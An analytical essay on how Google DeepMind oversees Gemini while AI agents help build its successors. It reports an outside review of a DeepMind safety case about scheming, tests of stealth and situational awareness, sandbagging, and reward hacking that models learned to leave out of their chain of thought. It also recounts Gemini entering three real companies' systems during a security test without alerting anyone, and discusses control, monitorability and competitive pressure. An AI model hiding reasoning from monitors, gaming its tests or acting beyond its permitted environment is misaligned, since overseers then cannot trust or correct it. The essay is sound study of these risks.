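Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, that about 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks would leave DeepMind in September for the unit that handles public policy and government relations. The move could make them more independent of the researchers whose models they judge. It could also put them under managers who have to defend Google's record to officials, and farther from the daily work that shows how much agents contribute. Which effect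 is stronger depends on whom the assessors report to and whether they can delay a release.

Google also does not name the body that makes the decision. It describes governance in a single paragraph, which covers clearly assigned responsibilities, legal, compliance and safety reviews, and a way to escalate difficult cases. It does not say who sits on the governance function or whether the head of Gemini's development has a vote. A large company may need different committees for different decisions, which would explain the general term. But the published description would fit both a committee of safety staff with the power to refuse and a group of product managers who need to meet a launch date, so human review could be strict or little more than a formality.

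### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

The quality of a decision also depends on the argument the governance function receives. Barrett and colleagues tested one such argument, a published safety case by Phuong and other DeepMind researchers (2025). Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

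Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for examining whether the evidence in a safety case supports its claims and whether any credible doubt remains. They broke the case into separate claims, looked for ways the model could cause harm, checked the cited research and built arguments for the opposite conclusion. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise the reviewers had little contact with the company.

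DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled people to cause severe harm, and that tests show Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If both claims are right, the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, so DeepMind doesn't have to prove that the model's aims are good.

The reviewers found the presentation clear and praised DeepMind for publishing its tests, but they doubted the first step of its argument. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers considered this analogy intuitive but thought it had little evidence behind it, and they offered two counter-examples in which ordinary checks failed without anyone having to hide anything. In July 2024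 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

CrowdStrike is the stronger example because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which they set at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. Both events were accidents, so they don't prove that a model could cause similar damage on purpose while people were watching it. But a deliberate change can look as harmless as a mistaken one. If a single bad update can get through ordinary checks and cause billions in losses, a model with access to the right system may need much less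 stealth than DeepMind assumed.

Barrett and colleagues had to define severe harm themselves because DeepMind had not defined it in the case. They could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether anyone had used the case to decide on Gemini 2.5 Pro's deployment or it was only a research exercise. They also pointed out that developers try to improve some of the abilities the case depends on, since a model that understands its situation is more useful. DeepMind should therefore have stated what behaviour would make the case invalid.

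The review took only about four person-months and was limited to public material, so some of what the team found missing may exist inside Google. It also examined a safety case for a model that Google has since replaced several times. The review shows that careful outsiders can find serious problems in a safety case, but it does not establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous or that Google's current safety cases have the same faults.

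Google also could not argue in a safety case that a model at one of the ML R&D levels was unable to speed up or automate research, because that ability is what put the model at that level. It could still argue that the model was bad at hiding its actions. Otherwise, it would need evidence that the model had no harmful tendencies, or that Google's safeguards would catch and stop the model if it did.

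## How DeepMind checks whether its models can be overseen

People who let a model work on its successor see only a small part of what it does. To judge how far to trust the rest, they need to know whether the model could act unnoticed, whether it tends to misbehave, and whether they can read its reasoning.

A good result on one of these points can partly offset a bad result on another. Engineers can usually catch a model that cheats often but clumsily, and a model that is good at hiding what it does will do little harm if it has no tendency to hide things. Readable reasoning helps in both cases because it can reveal a plan before the model carries it out.

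### Whether a model can act unnoticed

To get around its overseers, an agent has to know something about how they watch it and avoid their notice. DeepMind tests these two abilities, situational awareness and stealth, separately. In the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind's researchers used eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. They set the threshold for stealth at the 95th percentile of human ability, roughly the best person in a group of 20. None of the models they tested reached that threshold or the safety case's threshold for basic situational awareness.

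A situational awareness test might require an agent to work out from the files on its computer how often anyone reads its logs. A stealth test might give it an ordinary programming job and a second task it must finish without alerting a monitoring program. If the model fails even when testers openly ask it to hide what it is doing, the result is reassuring whatever aims the model has.

The human baseline is harder to interpret. The 95th percentile is much higher among security engineers than among the general public, and comparing one person with one agent ignores how many copies of the agent a company can run. With thousands of copies, a moderately skilled agent gets far more chances to evade oversight than an expert employee would. It also gets more chances to be caught, which helps the overseers if they take the first failure seriously.

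A clean test result is also less reassuring when an agent will have many chances to act. If an agent fails a stealth task in all 50 attempts, its true success rate could still be almost 6%, because an agent with that rate would fail 50 times in a row about one time in 20 ($0.942^{50} \approx 0.05$). At that rate, an agent that made one attempt in each of 400 nightly experiments would succeed about 23 times. Testers therefore need either a great many attempts or test tasks in which hiding is clearly easier than in real work.

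A model might also fail a test on purpose, which matters for Google's assessment of Argon against the tracked level for undermining human control. When Google assessed whether Argon could help people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, it also checked whether the model recognised tests and deliberately did badly. Deliberate failure is harder to rule out in stealth tests, because a model that could fail them convincingly would already have much of the skill they measure. Testers can make it less likely by training the model to do its best on similar tasks. They can also read the model's reasoning during the test, which helps if the model reports it honestly.

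### Whether it tends to misbehave

As agents get better at understanding their surroundings, the case for trusting them will depend more on how they tend to behave.

Google's alignment assessment of Argon covers specification gaming, cheating and overreach. Specification gaming means meeting the literal requirements of a task while defeating its purpose. An agent asked to speed up a training program could do this by skipping the slowest examples, which would improve the measured time but make the model worse. The agent would be cheating if it altered the script that grades its work, and overreaching if it took computing time from a colleague's project to find a real improvement.

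Overreach may be the hardest of these to notice in a research agent, because the agent's work can be excellent. A manager who looked only at the results would see a faster program and might give the agent a larger budget.

All of this can happen even if the model has no hostile aims. Developers train models by rewarding high scores, and a model can learn that shortcuts earn them. A model that does AI research can also pass this habit on to its successor. If an agent writes a grading program for its successor's training and leaves a loophole in it, even by accident, the training will reward the successor for using the loophole. The engineer who approved the grading program may see only that the successor's scores went up.

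Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to game those benchmarks.

A developer might find, for example, that a model cheats on 10% of test tasks, then train it on similar tasks and retest it until the rate falls to 1%. The model may have learned not to cheat, or it may have learned to recognize tasks that look like tests, in which case it would still cheat in real work. The score would be the same either way. Developers could distinguish the two cases better by using test tasks that they keep out of training entirely, or by having people review a random sample of what agents did in ordinary use. DeepMind is well placed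 to do the second because its agents run real experiments.

Google also made an overall assessment of the risk of losing control of Argon, and stated the assessment's scope and key assumptions. Stating the assumptions is good practice because critics can then challenge each one, which Barrett and colleagues found hard to do with the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case.

Any overall argument of this kind depends on at least four assumptions: the tests brought out the model's full ability, its behaviour in tests carries over to real work, the monitoring catches most of what goes wrong, and staff use the model roughly as the assessors expected. If each assumption had a 95% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four held would be about 81% ($0.95^4$). But they are not independent, because a model that recognised tests could undermine the first two at once. If it also recognised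 when a monitor was watching, the third would fail as well, and an assessor who treated the four as separate safeguards would be counting the same one several times.

Outside testers could look for such shared weaknesses. Google brought in independent testers for Argon, and its report has a section on their work under each of the three misuse risks: weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. The report has no such section under the tests of loss-of-control abilities or in the overall assessment of that risk, though outsiders may still have contributed to both. The difference is understandable, because an expert in biology can judge a model's answers from outside Google, while finding out how an agent behaves in DeepMind's research requires access to the company's systems and records.

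### Whether people can read its reasoning

A common way to monitor an agent is to have another AI model review its actions and chain of thought. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines "monitorability" as how well monitors can catch a given system misbehaving.

Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can think only so far in a single step of computation. To solve a hard problem, it writes an intermediate result in its chain of thought, reads it back and continues from there. A harmful plan that needs several such steps should therefore leave traces in the chain of thought.

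Two of DeepMind's senior safety researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, want to preserve this advantage. Their essay *The case for reasoning transparency* (2026) describes the chain of thought as a window into an AI's reasoning, which people can monitor for scheming and deception. They write that "we must strive to keep that window open". The essay was published by the DeepMind Institute, a platform started by researchers from Google and DeepMind, which states that its essays are not Google's official view. The essay is good evidence of what people in charge of safety at DeepMind want, but it does not oblige Google to build models with readable reasoning.

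Dragan had already endorsed a similar argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper she co-wrote with DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and researchers from several competing laboratories. The paper gives two reasons to expect useful reasoning text: models need to write things down to solve hard tasks, and they tend to do so even when they don't need to. The second reason is weaker, because further training can change that tendency. Korbak and colleagues also accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. Deleting one line from a log, for example, takes so little planning that an agent may not write any of it down.

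They describe several ways in which developers could lose the ability to read a model's reasoning. Training that rewards only correct final answers does nothing to keep the model's notes understandable, and they may become a private shorthand. Developers may also reward reasoning that looks good, or reward polished answers so strongly that the effect spreads to the reasoning. New kinds of models could do more of their thinking in internal numbers and write less of it down.

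Penalising bad thoughts in a model's chain of thought can easily backfire. In a hypothetical task, an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.6 and a cheat earns 1. The developer then subtracts 0.5 whenever the chain of thought mentions cheating. A cheat that the model mentions now earns 0.5, less than an honest attempt, but a cheat it doesn't mention still earns 1. Training would therefore favour cheating without mentioning it.

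Google found this effect when it looked back at one of its own small training runs, unconnected with any production model, in which training had put pressure on the model's thoughts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage from Argon's safety report. Over the run, signs of reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut that defeats the task) in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the thoughts, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the pressure on its thoughts caused the change.

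This could badly mislead an overseer. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. An overseer who counted only the hacks it mentioned would have concluded that hacking had fallen by about 10%. This was a single small run with one comparison, so the exact figures may not apply to Gemini 4. But the reward structure would lead one to expect an effect in this direction, and Google deserves credit for publishing the result.

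A model might also be able to change its reasoning text without any such training. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) reports that leading models had little ability to do this, which makes it harder for them to hide their intentions from a monitor. Gemini may be an exception, since Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro controlled its chain of thought better than any current model, and that Gemini models generally do so better than OpenAI's. Nobody knew this when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the benchmark for measuring it did not exist yet.

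OpenAI's reassuring result is weaker evidence about Gemini than about the models it describes best, so Google needs its own evidence that Gemini's reasoning is honest. This doesn't mean Gemini hides anything. Following an instruction about how to reason is different from deciding to deceive a monitor, and even a model with good control over its reasoning may be unable to solve a hard problem without writing down the important steps.

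The architecture of new models is a further threat. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model in a new way that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who wrote that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers thought Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to report such changes. His case suggests that supporting readable reasoning in principle may not be enough to preserve it when a company designs its next model.

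The problem also affects more than one model. On 2 December, the AI Security Institute reported that, based on its pre-release tests, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening.

Developers can at least measure how much harder it is becoming to monitor a model's reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Google belongs, recommends that companies develop standard tests of how clear, coherent and faithful a model's reasoning is, and publish the results with each model. It regards reading the reasoning as one layer of defence among several. In a talk about the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak went further and urged developers to use such measurements when they decide how to train and deploy models. He noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to discuss the subject when they released models.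 The recommendation would have more force if a company published not only the score but also how far it could fall before the company would change its training or withhold a model.

### Three companies' systems in May 2026

In May 2026, Gemini entered the systems of three real companies while Irregular, an outside security firm, was testing its hacking skills. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company's software in a test environment. The environment had internet access, which Irregular had not intended, and in one case the fictional company shared its name with a real one.

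Google says Gemini was trying to complete its task and stopped in all three cases once it identified the targets as real. The company also said the model did no damage, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), but it has not said which model was involved. Kerns (2026) reported in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini took no information from the systems.

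Google learned of the incidents from Irregular in late July, at least about two months after they happened. It told the affected companies but not the public, and confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. Sabin writes that the same faults at Irregular led to similar incidents with other laboratories' models. A person familiar with the matter told her outlet that Irregular and the laboratories had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards.

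Gemini does not appear to have hidden anything, so a low score for stealth would have offered no protection. Reading its reasoning might not have helped at first either, because a monitor working on the assumption that the targets were fictional would have seen a model doing what its testers had asked. The people in charge had a false belief about the environment, and actions that would have been harmless inside it were break-ins because they reached systems outside it.

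The model's situational awareness seems to have limited the harm, since an agent that never noticed it had reached real companies would presumably have carried on. Situational awareness can therefore make a well-behaved model safer, even though it makes a badly behaved one more dangerous. This is a good reason to assess what a model can do together with how it tends to behave.

Gemini stopped when it recognised its mistake, but it didn't alert anyone. That was the best opportunity to do so, and Google heard about the mistake only weeks later. Developers could require an agent to contact a person whenever it suspects that it has left its permitted environment, and have a monitor search its reasoning for such suspicions. DeepMind's research agents need the same protection, because an engineer may, for example, believe that an experiment is isolated from the data for the next Gemini when a shared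 folder connects the two.

Google's defences against its own agents, which it groups under the name "AI control", combine monitoring with measures to prevent harmful actions.

### Approving work and understanding it

The people who set up the May test approved an exercise without understanding its real conditions. The same can happen with ordinary research. An engineer can approve a 900-line change in two minutes because the automatic checks passed and the program runs faster, but may need all afternoon to understand it well enough to explain why it works and predict roughly when it would fail.

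People can easily keep approving every change as AI produces more, because they can spend less time on each one. If ten engineers each have ten hours a week for reviews, they can spend 30 minutes on each change when there are 200 a week, but only three minutes when there are 2,000. They can approve every change in both cases, but if it takes half an hour to understand one, the share they understand falls from all of them to at most 10%.

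The work may also become harder to follow. If the number of changes doubled every year and each took 25% longer to understand, the share of the work that the same engineers could understand would fall each year to 40% of the previous year's share ($1/(2 \times 1.25) = 0.4$). If they started out understanding everything, they would understand 16% after two years. Google still has some protection against this while people contribute to most code changes, because they learn about the work by doing it.

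One remedy is to study a random sample of changes closely, which is a decent way to find bad habits but a poor way to find rare sabotage. If reviewers examine 5% of all changes and an agent has put the same kind of shortcut into 20 of them, the reviewers have about a 64% chance of selecting at least one ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). If the agent made only one harmful change, the chance is 5%.

AI reviewers can read everything, and Google could hardly manage without them at this scale. How much they add depends on whether they make different mistakes. Two independent reviewers that each miss 10% of harmful changes would together miss 1%. If both came from the same family of models and tended to miss the same changes, they could together miss nearly 10%. People who rely on these reviewers would also need a way to check them.

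Google could instead require agents to produce work that people can follow. This would fit Winter's (2026) argument in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in AI's capabilities must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. But engineers would then have to reject a change that makes training 2% faster if nobody could explain why it works, giving up a measurable gain to avoid a risk that may never materialise.

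## Oversight and the aim of leading the field

Kavukcuoglu called being at the frontier "priority zero" and promised in the same interview never to give up human oversight completely. A company can lead the field and still have somebody who can see and stop what its AI does. But when an engineer turns down a 2% faster training method because nobody can explain it, Google gives up a little of the speed it needs to stay at the frontier. The harder question is which aim Google would compromise, and how far, if a proper check meant losing its lead.

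### A fixed limit or one aim among several

Oversight could be a fixed limit. Google would then compete as hard as it liked, as long as people could still follow and stop the work to some minimum standard. A building firm may treat fire regulations this way. Its main aim is to finish first, and it doesn't rank the regulations against that aim because they apply to all its work.

Alternatively, managers could weigh oversight against speed. They would prefer more oversight, other things being equal, but would accept less for a large enough gain in speed.

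Let $F(x)$ be the competitive value of a plan $x$, and $O(x)$ the amount of oversight it includes. If managers set a fixed minimum $m$ for oversight, they choose the plan with the highest $F(x)$ among those with $O(x) \ge m$. If they instead weigh the two aims against each other, they choose the plan with the highest $F(x) + wO(x)$, where $w$ is the weight they give oversight.

These rules often lead to the same decision. Suppose a review finds that a monitoring program misses some of an agent's commands, which puts oversight below the minimum, and that a repair would delay the release by three weeks. Managers who weigh the aims against each other value the repair at five points and subtract one point for each week of delay, so they wait, as they would under a fixed limit. Then a rival announces a launch, and the managers now subtract three points for each week. The delay now outweighs the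 repair by nine points to five, so they release the model, though under a fixed limit they would still wait.

A delay when Google has little to lose by waiting is therefore weak evidence of a fixed limit. Outsiders would learn much more if Google waited when it had a lot to lose. Even then, a company that writes its own limit can relax it under pressure, and a limit that is relaxed whenever the company would lose too much by keeping it works much like one consideration to be balanced against others.

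Kavukcuoglu's reported wording supports a fixed limit only at the lowest level of oversight. Above that level, it leaves managers free to weigh oversight against the aim of leading the field. His September remark that nothing mattered except the frontier also sounds more like weighing the two aims than setting a fixed limit, though he was probably speaking loosely.

### A delayed model and a missing report

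The best public evidence that Google will hold back a leading model is its treatment of Carbon. Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that on 28 October Google gave Carbon only to selected cybersecurity defenders. Google promised a broad release "as soon as possible", after it had gathered feedback and worked on the model's guardrails. Carbon then led an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, with 59 points to 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Developers, businesses and consumers had to wait until 10 November, when Kavukcuoglu (2026) published *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

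Carbon led by only one point, so waiting 13 days risked letting a rival overtake it before most customers had tried it. But Google had already announced the model and enjoyed the publicity of first place, so it gave up less than a company that kept a finished model secret. The wait may not have been entirely Google's choice. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, an entry in a software directory, Google was putting the model through the US government's voluntary testing before release.

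The delay also seems to have been about outsiders who might misuse Carbon for cyberattacks. The public accounts don't show that Google's own researchers had to wait before using it, and their use is what matters for self-improvement.

However, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without the usual safety report, while advertising that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Critics said this broke commitments that Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google launched the model before publishing the one part of the safety process that outsiders could read, though this doesn't prove that it skipped the tests. Google published Argon's long report with the model, so its practice has since improved.

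Neither case shows which rule Google follows. Managers who weighed the two aims could have accepted a short delay for Carbon and released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the paperwork was ready. A fixed limit would also allow both decisions if it covered testing but not publication. The evidence lacks a public case in which Google slowed its own automated research because people could no longer follow it.

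### Four models in 36 days

The pace of the autumn releases looks like evidence that reviews were short. Kavukcuoglu announced the first model on 30 September as "rolling out soon" (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026) and introduced the third on 12 November (*Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, 2026).

| Model | Announced | General release | Days since the previous general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 30 September | 13 October | – |
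| Carbon | 28 October | 10 November | 28 |
| Hydrogen | 12 November | 12 November | 2 |
| Neon | 18 November | 18 November | 6 |

The four releases span 36 days, so the three intervals between them average 12 days. The actual intervals range from two days to 28, and none is close to 12. The average rises to about 16 days if measured between the four announcements, which span 49 days.

Neither average measures how long a review took, because Google can review several models at once. Google could release a model every 12 days whether each review took two days or 60. With 60-day reviews, it would have five under way at a time on average.

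There may also have been fewer full assessments than releases, because Google's rules don't require one for every updated version. If all four models came mainly from one initial training run, the rules could have required only one. Carbon is the most likely to have needed a second, since Franzen reports that it was substantially better than Argon at coding.

Google also had time to plan. In the Arabic edition of the interview, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (موريس, 2026), Kavukcuoglu says that six or seven months earlier DeepMind identified the investments it needed, and that these gradually produced results. A schedule made that far ahead could easily include several weeks for each review.

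Google had little time to learn from one general release before the next. Hydrogen came out two days after Carbon, and Neon six days after that. If users took two weeks to find a fault in Carbon, both of the other models would already have been on sale. The cybersecurity defenders had Carbon from late October, but their feedback would have helped only with faults that showed up in their kind of work.

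Overlapping reviews also strain staff. A fixed team running five reviews at once has a fifth of its time for each, however long the reviews last. The hours that qualified people spent on each model would therefore be a better measure of oversight than the number of days between launches.

### Whether a leader can afford caution

The best reason for someone who cares about oversight to want Google at the frontier is probably that a leading developer has more influence on how others behave. If the best model on the market came with readable reasoning and a published safety case, customers could ask other companies for the same. Few people would notice the good example of a laboratory that supervised its agents perfectly but had fallen years behind.

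But rivals will copy whatever they think put the leader in front. If they believe Google won by giving its agents more compute and fewer human checks, they will do the same. Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement for Gemini's success, which could encourage them to do so, whatever he intended.

A lead can also give a company time to be cautious. A company eight weeks ahead could spend three of them on a review and still be first. But this argument depends on having a large enough lead, and Carbon's one-point lead was hardly comfortable. A company that feels safe only when it is well ahead may keep postponing the reviews that its lead was supposed to allow.

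Some oversight also improves the product. Reviewers who catch a false improvement before the large training run save compute and prevent a worse model. Customers want agents that follow instructions, and Google advertised this quality in Carbon. According to TrustList, Google reported that no attacks succeeded in a test of indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in material an agent reads.

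The overlap ends where a fault doesn't hurt sales. If a research agent took computing time from other projects without permission, the next Gemini might be better as a result, and no customer would complain. A model can also take first place while becoming less reliable in some respect. According to Franzen, Carbon did so, with a higher hallucination rate (roughly, how often a model makes up an answer when it lacks the correct one) than Argon on a test of factual knowledge.

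The argument that the aims conflict starts with the time reviews take. Suppose Google needs ten weeks to build each generation, including two for review, while a rival that skips review needs eight. After 40 weeks Google has built four generations and the rival five. If each generation is 20% better than the last on some scale, the rival is 20% ahead. After 80 weeks the rival has built ten generations to Google's eight and is 44% ahead ($1.2^2 = 1.44$). A two-week delay would be a nuisance for an ordinary product, but here it recurs in every cycle, so the gap keeps growing.

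Skipping reviews can also cause delays. If the rival had to rebuild one in five generations because of a serious fault, it too would have only four usable generations after 40 weeks, and the reviews would not have put Google behind. Google is well placed to find out from its own records how often a review prevents such a loss.

Google could also start on the next generation while reviewers finish reviewing the current one, so that the review no longer lengthens the cycle. The *Frontier Safety Framework* permits this, because it doesn't require anyone to accept the remaining risk before further development. But if the reviewers found that the current model's agents were untrustworthy, weeks of those agents' work would already be part of the next model, and managers could act on the finding only by discarding that work.

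Automation also puts a slower kind of pressure on oversight. If people approve five steps in building a model and each approval adds four days, a manager can save four days by removing one approval and reasonably point out that four remain. The next manager can make the same argument when three would remain. A promise never to give up oversight completely would prevent only the removal of the last approval.

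Supporters of automation can reply that the five checks aren't equally useful. If Google dropped four hurried approvals and spent eight days instead of four on the one before the large training run, it would save 12 days and might well understand the model better. This is a good answer as long as the company spends some of the saved time on oversight. A competitor that spends none of it that way will be faster, at least until something goes wrong, so each company has a reason to spend a little less time on oversight.

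### What rivals can change under Google's rules

The Framework contains language that fits each reading. A high-risk use of a model at one of the critical levels may go ahead "only after" the governance function has found the remaining risk acceptable, which reads like a fixed limit. But Google also aims at "balancing safety with innovation" when it decides what risk is acceptable, so how strict the limit is depends on how Google weighs the two.

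Google writes in the Framework that some safeguards are "most effective when adopted by industry as a whole", and that its own adoption would protect society only if all relevant organisations did something similar. This is true of theft, because a thief can steal an equally dangerous model from the company with the weakest security. Google could use the point to argue for common rules or to excuse itself from acting alone. The Framework supports the first use more directly, since it recommends minimum security levels for the entire field.

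This is less true of human oversight. If DeepMind's engineers catch an agent sabotaging the next Gemini, they have prevented harm even if no other company checks its agents. Google can reduce the danger from its own models without its rivals' cooperation, although it can't remove the danger from theirs.

Rivals' safeguards can also affect how Google judges the risk of its own models. When Google assesses whether people could misuse a model, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of similar public models. If those models are just as capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Attackers could already get the same help elsewhere, so one more release may add little extra risk.

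If every company reasons this way, safeguards across the industry could sink to the level of the least careful company with a comparable model. Suppose the first unprotected model adds ten units of risk and each later one adds one. The first company to release such a model does most of the damage, and every other company can describe its own contribution as small.

The clause gives the leading company less room to use this excuse than it gives its rivals. If the leader's model can do something dangerous that no other public model can do, the company has no comparable model to cite. But when several models are within two points of each other, as in late October, companies may often be able to call their models comparable.

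Google's list of factors for the risks of AI research includes how prone the model is to misbehave and how often similar models have done so, but not rivals' safeguards. Leaving those out is sensible, because an agent that deceives its overseers at DeepMind is no less dangerous if a worse one exists elsewhere. But rivals' security can still affect Google's own. A footnote applies the same caveats to the research levels, so Google may adjust its recommended protection for a model's weights if comparable public models have less, or judge its security adequate because it matches what others apply to similar models.

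Google's rules therefore mostly exclude competitors' actions from decisions about the danger Kavukcuoglu named, losing control of a superintelligence. This supports the fixed-limit reading. Competitive pressure would have to act through the people who decide what risk is acceptable, and they work for a company with a great deal of money at stake.

### Investors, search profits and scarce chips

Alphabet plans to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Faisal reports that investors worried about that spending wiped about half a trillion dollars off its market value in a single day in October. موريس adds that executives hope the new models will win back users and raise profits. Some also fear that AI will reduce Google's revenue from web search without replacing it.

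Investors objected to the size of the bill, so the fall is not direct evidence that they would punish a delay for safety. But the obvious way to justify the bill is to sell better models soon, and the spending continues during any extra month of review a manager asks for.

Shareholders also have a lot to lose from an accident. If a serious one would cost Alphabet half a trillion dollars in market value, a $1 billion delay would pay for itself by reducing the chance of that accident by 0.2 percentage points. These numbers are invented but not absurd, and on them self-interest alone would justify considerable caution. But the cost of a delay appears in the next quarter's results, while nobody can point to an accident it prevented. Alphabet's share price also wouldn't reflect much of the harm to everyone else.

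The two aims may conflict most often over computing power. Morris writes that Kavukcuoglu's role as chief AI architect lets him help settle disputes over scarce resources, especially TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Kavukcuoglu accepts that teams will compete for chips and budgets but denies that one team's gain is another's loss, since the teams build on each other's work.

Kavukcuoglu may be right over the course of a year, since a monitoring program that stops agents from wasting experiments could free up as much chip time as it uses. But on any given night, a chip that runs a monitor can't also run an experiment. Oversight could weaken through hundreds of small budget decisions, none of which would look like a choice between safety and speed. Kavukcuoglu, who has called the frontier "priority zero", also helps settle such disputes.

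Professional pride adds to the financial pressure. In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepMind was no longer a leading laboratory. Gemini researchers said they hung the report at their desks as motivation, and they demanded a retraction once their models were back on top in November. Kavukcuoglu said he liked some friendly banter. This pride is ordinary, and Google probably couldn't have recovered without it. But close oversight depends partly on the same researchers stopping to question a result that would put them ahead.

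### Warnings from inside DeepMind

Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, put the priorities in a different order in September, two months before Kavukcuoglu's interview. He told the *Financial Times* that AI was improving very fast and that the industry must not let capabilities advance faster than safety, according to a report by the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS, *DeepMind共同創辦人警告AI發展不能超越安全 籲審慎看待AGI*. Legg thought it worth considering a proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, to slow the release of frontier models for safety, but said that people still had to work out how to do it.

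Taken literally, Legg's principle means that if safety work falls behind, capability work has to wait, whatever rivals are doing. But he was careful not to commit Google to a slowdown, and he was talking about the whole industry, where no company would lose its place if all of them delayed together. Kavukcuoglu could agree with the principle and still want Google to be first until such an arrangement exists. The two men would clearly disagree only if safety work fell behind and no rival agreed to wait.

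James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, said the only race Google wanted to run was the race to get the technology right. This is hard to test, because someone who believes Google is more careful than its rivals can regard beating them as part of getting AI right. To separate the two aims, Manyika would have to describe a situation in which Google should let another company go first.

Shah and Dragan's essay is more specific about the pressure. According to ifeng's *DeepMind联合创始人警告* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, they argue that competition may weaken companies' motivation to keep AI reasoning transparent and that regulation could help. They also think companies can keep building more capable models if they design transparency in from the start. Their main example was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and DeepMind's staff can more easily see the effect of competition on a rival than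 on their own employer.

Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer who worked on AGI safety and alignment at DeepMind and left in July 2026, was blunter. Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026) reported that he wrote on X on 14 September that AI could kill everyone and that "we might be running out of time to avoid this outcome". His warning concerns AI in general and does not accuse DeepMind of neglecting oversight. He also left before Kavukcuoglu took charge. But his warning bears on the argument that a leader can secure its position first and be careful later, because if he is right, there may not be enough time left to do so.

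### How other companies rank control and speed

Microsoft's code for its own AI explicitly ranks human control first and forbids models from pretending to be human or refusing to be switched off, as TVBS noted in a September headline.

The two rankings apply to different decisions, although this one looks like the reverse of "priority zero". Microsoft's code covers how a model should behave, while Kavukcuoglu was ranking a company's aims. Microsoft could train perfectly obedient models and still rush them to market, and Google could adopt the same code without changing its release schedule. The code would help with one part of the problem, because people could stop an agent that accepts being stopped, but it wouldn't make anyone decide to stop it.

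Amodei's proposal is closer to the choice Google faces because it concerns a company's own pace. According to ifeng, he suggested slowing the release of frontier models without completely pausing research and development. That would give outsiders more time to prepare for each model, and safety staff more time to test it before millions of people use it.

The proposal has a large gap when applied to self-improving AI. A laboratory could withhold a new model from the public for six months while its agents build the next one. If each internal generation took ten weeks, the laboratory would be more than two generations ahead of its public model by the time of the release. Public releases would slow, but the self-improvement that worries Kavukcuoglu would continue at full speed. To slow it, companies would have to agree on limits for internal use, such as how much compute agents may control before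 people have reviewed their work.

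## Who outside Google can hold it to the promise

If Google reduced human oversight of Gemini's development, the engineers who review it would know at once, but Google would have to tell hardly anyone else. Kavukcuoglu's remark creates no specific duty because it contains nothing an outsider could measure. Google has more definite obligations under a California law, an EU code of practice and an accord it signed at the White House. Most of the duties in the law and the code apply when a model is released, so both are weaker for work that stays inside the company.

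### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 29 September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Google exceeds the revenue threshold and very probably meets the computing requirement.

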